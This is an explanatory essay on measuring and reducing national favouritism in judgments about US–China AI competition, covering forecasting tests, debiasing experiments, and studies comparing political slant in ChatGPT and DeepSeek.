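A forecast that an event will happen by a certain date can eventually be checked, and the forecaster's loyalties can't change the result. Useful questions about AI would come in matching pairs, such as whether a named American company will publish its promised safety report by 30 June and whether a named Chinese company will do the same. Forecasters could also be asked whether either government will let foreign experts inspect a large data centre next year.

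Suppose the Ohioan makes forecasts about ten dated promises by American actors and ten by Chinese ones. She later compares her average forecast with what happened:

| Promises | Her average forecast | Kept | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten American | 85% | 60% | 25 points too high |
| Ten Chinese | 30% | 50% | 20 points too low |

She was right that the American actors were more reliable, by 60% to 50%, but she expected a gap of 55 points, not 10. Her errors in opposite directions suggest that she favours her own side. If she had been 25 points too high for both countries, she would only have been too optimistic about promises in general. With only ten promises from each country, luck could easily shift the result by 20 points, so she would need many more questions to measure the bias well. The Sichuanese could take the same test, and might make the opposite errors.

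Loyalty can still influence which questions people ask. An American might ask whether China will censor a chatbot, and a Chinese person whether the United States will use AI in a military strike. Each side could write half the questions, and both could agree beforehand on who decides whether a promise was kept. Forecasters also need a reason to be honest, such as a prize for accuracy, because patriots may care more about predicting their country's success than about being right.

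Most AI forecasting seems to be about when the technology will arrive, but some expert predictions are about countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* looks ahead to 2035. Its respondents expected, for instance, that different markets would adopt competing standards for the most advanced AI models. Nobody can confirm that for years, and people would first have to agree on what counts as a competing standard. A large set of paired questions that resolve within a year would be far more useful for checking favouritism.

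Even accurate short-range forecasts are weak evidence about who should control advanced AI in the long run. A government that wants other countries to trust it has a reason to keep small promises whether or not it would abuse overwhelming power later. So if Chinese companies published nine of their ten promised reports, an American would learn something about those companies, but very little about how the Communist Party would use superintelligence.

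The forecasts are more useful for measuring the forecaster's bias. The Ohioan couldn't tell by reflection how much her loyalty had distorted her reading of the evidence, but a few hundred resolved questions would give her an estimate. If she repeatedly overrated American actors and underrated Chinese ones, she should expect the same error in her opinion about the far future, which she can never check against results. If she made no such error over several years, she would have some reason to trust her preference for an American lead more. But people who judge next year's events fairly might still fall back on loyalty when they think about the distant future.

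## Can judges, human or machine, be made more impartial?

The Ohioan could learn from her forecasts how far she leans towards American actors, but that wouldn't stop her leaning. Psychologists have tested several ways of making people fairer. Asking people how they would have judged the evidence if it had pointed the other way has helped, but asking them to imagine a rival's point of view has sometimes made them more hostile. Some people put political questions to an AI model instead, assuming it has no national bias, but American and Chinese models answer some of those questions very differently.

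### Imagining the opposite result

People may judge unfairly because they don't consider the opposite possibility. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as objective as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. The other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had the same result.

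Asking people to be fair probably does little because most think they already are. Asking how they would have treated the opposite result gives them something specific to check, and works like a name-swap test done in one's head. Suppose an American reads that a Chinese company missed a deadline for publishing its safety tests, and believes it at once. She then asks what she would have done if the article had said the company met the deadline. If she would have checked who owned the newspaper, she should check now.

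Later researchers used the method against a different bias, the tendency to be swayed by a number one has just heard. In two studies, one with experts in a real-world setting, a suggested number swayed people less after they had thought of reasons it might be wrong. These studies support the general idea, but they don't repeat the 1984 experiments, which were small. The method also corrects only how a person reads new evidence, not a biased starting estimate.

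### Imagining the rival's point of view

Diplomats and scholars often recommend looking at a dispute from the other side's point of view. They hope this will ease the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, another sees this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. A race to build military AI could easily follow this pattern.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the advice with parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in 2016, using scenarios set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Each public thought its own side was acting defensively and the other offensively, and Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones. The researchers asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first. Abbe (2026) reports in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US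 Army War College monograph, that this made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory move with one of their own, but made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate because they took the move as a sign of weakness.

Perspective-taking can backfire because people imagine the rival's thinking based on what they already believe about it. A Chinese respondent who thinks Washington wants to dominate Asia will imagine an American official with that aim, and will see a retreat by that official as a chance to press harder. In his summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Quek writes that perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive threats to their identity and goals.

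The Chinese respondents in 2016 were probably no less able to take another view, but they distrusted the country whose view they were taking. Abbe describes a laboratory task in which a partner on the far side of a grid asks the participant to move objects, some of which the partner can't see. American students failed to take full account of the partner's view in 24% of trials, and Chinese students almost never made this mistake. A similar experiment with British and Taiwanese participants, however, found little difference between them.

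Americans might now react in the same way. The share of Americans who considered China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, and Abbe suspects that their preferences have moved closer to those of the Chinese respondents. But American opinion of China has improved since, with 27% viewing it favourably in 2026, up from 14% in 2023, so only a new experiment could show how Americans would react now.

Simple reminders don't seem to work much better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of facts that scholars expect to calm such fears, including trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. Because the experiments were run twice, about three years apart,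 this finding is more reliable than one from a single survey.

Asking Americans to take a foreign leader's view can change some of their opinions. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves tested this in an experiment with 4,788 Americans, varying whether the country was China or India and whether the issue was climate change or nuclear weapons. The exercise increased support for cooperation among independents and moderate Republicans, but it changed little for many participants, including most people with strong party loyalties.

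People may also try hard to understand another view and still get it wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, recruited 839 Americans and asked half of them how far climate change or illegal immigration threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or lost money. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who thought the issue dangerous themselves did better than chance. The other guessers' answers fell within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would have, though their misses were closer than random ones. They were evidently trying, but misunderstood the people who were worried.

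If this carries over to AI, an American who sees no threat in an American lead will struggle to guess why a Chinese official fears it, and a Chinese official who thinks his government harmless will misjudge an American who fears it. The finding may not carry over fully, because everyone in the experiment lived in the same country and argued about familiar issues. Asking the guessers to think first about the worried people's emotions didn't significantly improve their guesses.

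Taking another person's perspective can also make people less generous and less honest when they are competing. Abbe describes a game in which students in Zhejiang province could send money to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when they were cooperating and less when they were competing. In other experiments, competitors who took their opponent's perspective became more willing to lie, apparently because they expected the opponent to be selfish and felt entitled to protect themselves.

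The best evidence for perspective-taking comes from pairs of Canadians who negotiated in a simulated arms race. When both people in a pair took the other's perspective, the pair tended to gain more and reach more peaceful outcomes. This suggests that perspective-taking may help when both sides do it, which a government can't arrange alone. Sympathy for the opponent, unlike understanding, was associated with losses and fewer peaceful outcomes.

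Abbe instead proposes "perspective seeking", which means looking for information about what the other side thinks and using it to test one's assumptions. This addresses the mistake Landau-Wells found, since someone who reads what Chinese officials have written doesn't have to make up their views. Oskamp and Hartry's study provides some evidence that it would work, because the students' double standard shrank when they received information from both sides.

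### Dwelling on what people share

Another approach is to remind people of their common humanity. In minimal-group experiments, favouritism shrank when researchers stressed equality, but most of those groups had no history of conflict.

Thinking about similarities can at least help people judge a foreign public more accurately. Abbe cites a study in which American and British students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, though the groups were in fact quite similar. American adults made better estimates when researchers first prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

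In another study, American adults favoured reducing military activity in the South China Sea, but generally assumed that Chinese citizens would rather escalate. Those who felt more similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preferences. This assumption is kinder, but it is right only where the two publics are alike. An American who assumes that Chinese officials share her views on a free press will misread them.

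News coverage may matter as much as deliberate reminders. In one experiment, 127 Americans watched CNN interviews in which experts described economic ties between the United States and China as good or bad. In the task that followed, the favourable interviews reduced pre-emptive strikes against Chinese opponents, but not Japanese ones. The unfavourable interviews made participants angrier about China's rise and more likely to strike.

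Governments can use similar methods on their own citizens. Quek, of the University of Hong Kong, and Samuel Chan tested messages that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The messages made Chinese respondents more likely to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they didn't change how respondents felt about that rival. They worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless the government's attempt to persuade them was obvious. Patriots may cooperate because their government wants them to, which helps keep the peace but doesn't make them more impartial.

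### Paying for accuracy and arguing with opponents

People sometimes give biased answers to support their side, not because they believe them. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), the political scientist John Bullock and his colleagues asked Americans factual questions whose answers flattered one party, and offered some of them small payments for answering correctly or admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Apparently, many participants knew the right answer, or were aware that they didn't, but gave a partisan answer when they weren't paid.

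Paying people for accuracy does less to correct errors they sincerely believe. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment stayed biased in private even though they could earn $3 for an accurate estimate. Paying for accuracy also requires a known answer, and the question of who should control superintelligence doesn't have one.

Putting people in a group doesn't by itself make them fairer, although foreign judges partly cancelled out individual loyalties in ski jumping. Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments on whether groups show biases that make conflict more likely, including reactive devaluation. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more prone to disagreement. But the biases they studied can affect everyone in the same direction, whereas American and Chinese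 judges might lean in opposite directions. A panel drawn from both countries could therefore still do better, though that would need its own experiment.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree beforehand on a test that could show one of them wrong, and carry it out together. Each can object to a slanted question before either knows the result.

This seems to be the only one of these remedies that researchers have formally tried on a dispute about advanced AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups, made up of 22 forecasters and AI experts in total. One group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, but neither group moved much towards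 the other.

The collaboration was still useful, because it left both groups with questions that had resolution dates and that they agreed were relevant. But they disagreed about how dangerous AI is, and they did not represent rival nations. An American and a Chinese official would have more trouble agreeing, and the Chinese official might not be free to concede.

### Fifty questions for ChatGPT and DeepSeek

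Researchers have studied national slant more directly in AI models, because they can ask a model the same question as many times as they like. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 model 50 questions about world politics, in English and through the free public websites, as an ordinary user would. All three researchers work at Brazilian institutions, so they belong to neither the American nor the Chinese side.

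The researchers first had ChatGPT and DeepSeek predict, from 1 to 5, how far American and Chinese views would diverge on each question. ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme divergence on 30 questions and DeepSeek on 25. They then measured how much the two models' own answers differed, both with a program that compares the meaning of texts and by having the models rate the difference from 1 to 5. The answers differed less than the models had predicted for the two countries. Both models blamed the Ottoman government for the Armenian genocide, for example, and both agreed that the United States had supported dictatorships in Latin America during the Cold War.

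Some answers did differ in revealing ways:

| Question | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Does Taiwan belong to China? | Self-governing, though China claims it | No answer |
| Is China a democracy? | No, a one-party state | One-party, but with its own "socialist democracy" |
| Is the war in Ukraine a "special operation"? | No, an invasion, with the UN and NATO as authorities | Widely regarded as unlawful aggression, followed by China's official position |
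| Who won the war in Afghanistan? | The Taliban | No clear victory in the traditional sense |

The last answer was more favorable to the United States than ChatGPT's, as were DeepSeek's answers on whether Washington was forcing a trade war and whether the United Nations was an American puppet. Neither model simply repeats its government's position.

DeepSeek gave no answer to six of the 50 questions. Sometimes it began to answer, but the website then replaced the text with a suggestion to discuss maths, coding or logic, so the filter seems to be separate from the model. The filter rejected another six questions when Pacheco and colleagues pasted in ChatGPT's answers for DeepSeek to compare with its own. Anyone using DeepSeek as a judge would therefore get no verdict on 12 of the 50 questions, mostly ones that ChatGPT had rated as highly divisive. Dropping them would create a selection effect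 that makes the two models look more alike than they are.

The study has limits. Low disagreement could mean that both models gave vague answers, and the models were partly grading their own work. On Ukraine, the two answers scored as dissimilar in the text comparison, but the models rated them as mostly in agreement. Both companies have also released newer models since.

An even smaller test shows how easily people can read national bias into a single exchange. Manor (2025), in *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral why America supports Ukraine. Mistral's answer mentioned Europe most, and DeepSeek's pointed out that the United States could weaken a rival without risking its own soldiers. Manor saw the outlook of each model's home country in these answers. But DeepSeek's answer also stressed Russian war crimes and energy blackmail, which hardly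 suits a government on good terms with Moscow. A model's answers vary each time, so Manor would have needed many from each model to distinguish national differences from this ordinary variation.

A model's judgments can also depend on the language of the question. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and his colleagues had a range of models describe well-known political figures in English and Chinese. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts, but the same model's answers could also differ between the two languages. An American and a Chinese person who consult the same chatbot, each in their own language, may therefore both think that a neutral source supports them.

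### How a model acquires a slant

A model can pick up a national slant at several stages. Companies first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If most of the articles about Taiwan there come from American newspapers, the model will tend to reproduce their assumptions, even if nobody at the company intended it.

The company then tunes the model, and a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The raters' opinions and the company's instructions to them can both affect the result. For example, a rater in California and one in Hangzhou might disagree about which answers sound like propaganda, and so mark down different ones.

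Government rules also give companies a reason to consider how officials will react to a model's answers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". American law has no such general requirement, but in 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Chinese rule reaches much further, since it covers what the public can use.

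Pacheco and colleagues suspect that it is hard to give a model one consistent ideology, because it learns from so much varied text. Blocking a few subjects may be easier than changing how the model discusses everything else, which would explain why DeepSeek refused some questions and gave fairly ordinary answers to others. The researchers worry more about subtle slant than about refusals. A user can see that DeepSeek refuses questions about Taiwan, but may not notice which authorities an answer cites or whose security concerns it leaves out.

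### Why two models are not a balanced panel

A user might consult an American and a Chinese model and average their verdicts. This can cancel errors that point in opposite directions, but it leaves any error the models share.

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale found such an error in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025). They had four models, including ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on 24 subjects. The models' ratings were similar when they weren't told who wrote a text. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, every model agreed with them less, especially DeepSeek's.

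This is a name-swap test run on AI models. Simple national loyalty can't explain the result, because DeepSeek is Chinese. A user who averaged the American and Chinese models' judgments would still have marked the Chinese author down.

Suppose a Chinese proposal deserves 60 points out of 100 on its terms. Both models take off ten points because the author is Chinese, and each then favours its own country by eight:

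| | Deserved score | Shared error | Own-side slant | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 60 | −10 | −8 | 42 |
| Chinese model | 60 | −10 | +8 | 58 |
| Average | 60 | −10 | 0 | 50 |

The average removes the own-side slant only because the two slants are equally large. If the Chinese model favoured its own side by just two points, its score would be 52 and the average 47. The user might then take the smaller gap between the models as a sign that they were closer to the truth.

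Adding more models may not make judgments more impartial, because models from different companies can learn from much of the same text and may share the same biases. Pacheco and colleagues suggest this overlap in training text as one reason why some of ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers were so alike.

### A procedure for a policy team

A team of officials could still use the remedies that have some evidence behind them. Suppose a rival government offers to exchange confidential reports of serious AI accidents, and the team has to advise on whether to accept. It could proceed as follows:

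1. Each member privately writes down how likely the rival is to keep the bargain, before any discussion. In another experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less after new information.
2. One member puts the evidence into its simplest form, such as "kept six of ten similar promises", for both countries. Simpler figures reduced bias in Gustafsson and colleagues' experiment.
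3. Members rate the terms without knowing which government proposed them, then learn the name and rate them again. Anyone whose rating changes has to point to something in that government's record that justifies it.
4. For each important report, members ask whether they would have trusted it if it had reached the opposite conclusion.
5. The team reads what the rival's officials and critics have actually written about the proposal, and questions some of them if it can, instead of imagining their motives.
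6. Members use American and Chinese models to find objections they have missed. They put each question in both languages with the country names swapped, and discard any verdict that changes with the name for no stated reason. They don't count the models' verdicts as votes.

Officials often know about an offer before they see the paper, so the third step may need outsiders. The team could run a name-swap test on them, but it would need a fair number of people. If ratings on a seven-point scale typically vary by 1.5 points from person to person, chance alone will often shift the gap between two groups of four by a point. With 100 readers in each group, chance would usually shift it by only about 0.2 points, so a gap of half a point would probably not be due to chance.

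The list leaves out appeals to be fair, which were less effective than considering the opposite. It also leaves out any exercise in which officials imagine the rival's feelings, and it doesn't depend on a diverse team correcting itself in discussion.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and its parts may help less in combination than their separate results suggest. Most of the experiments used students or members of the public, and several concerned the death penalty or party politics, so the benefits could be smaller for officials whose careers depend on defending a national position. If a minister chose the members because they already agreed with him, their private estimates will agree with his too.

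The procedure suits the accident-reporting offer because the offer's terms are specific and can be compared with similar promises. It would help much less in judging who should control superintelligence, because no government has had such power and so there is no record to put in the table.
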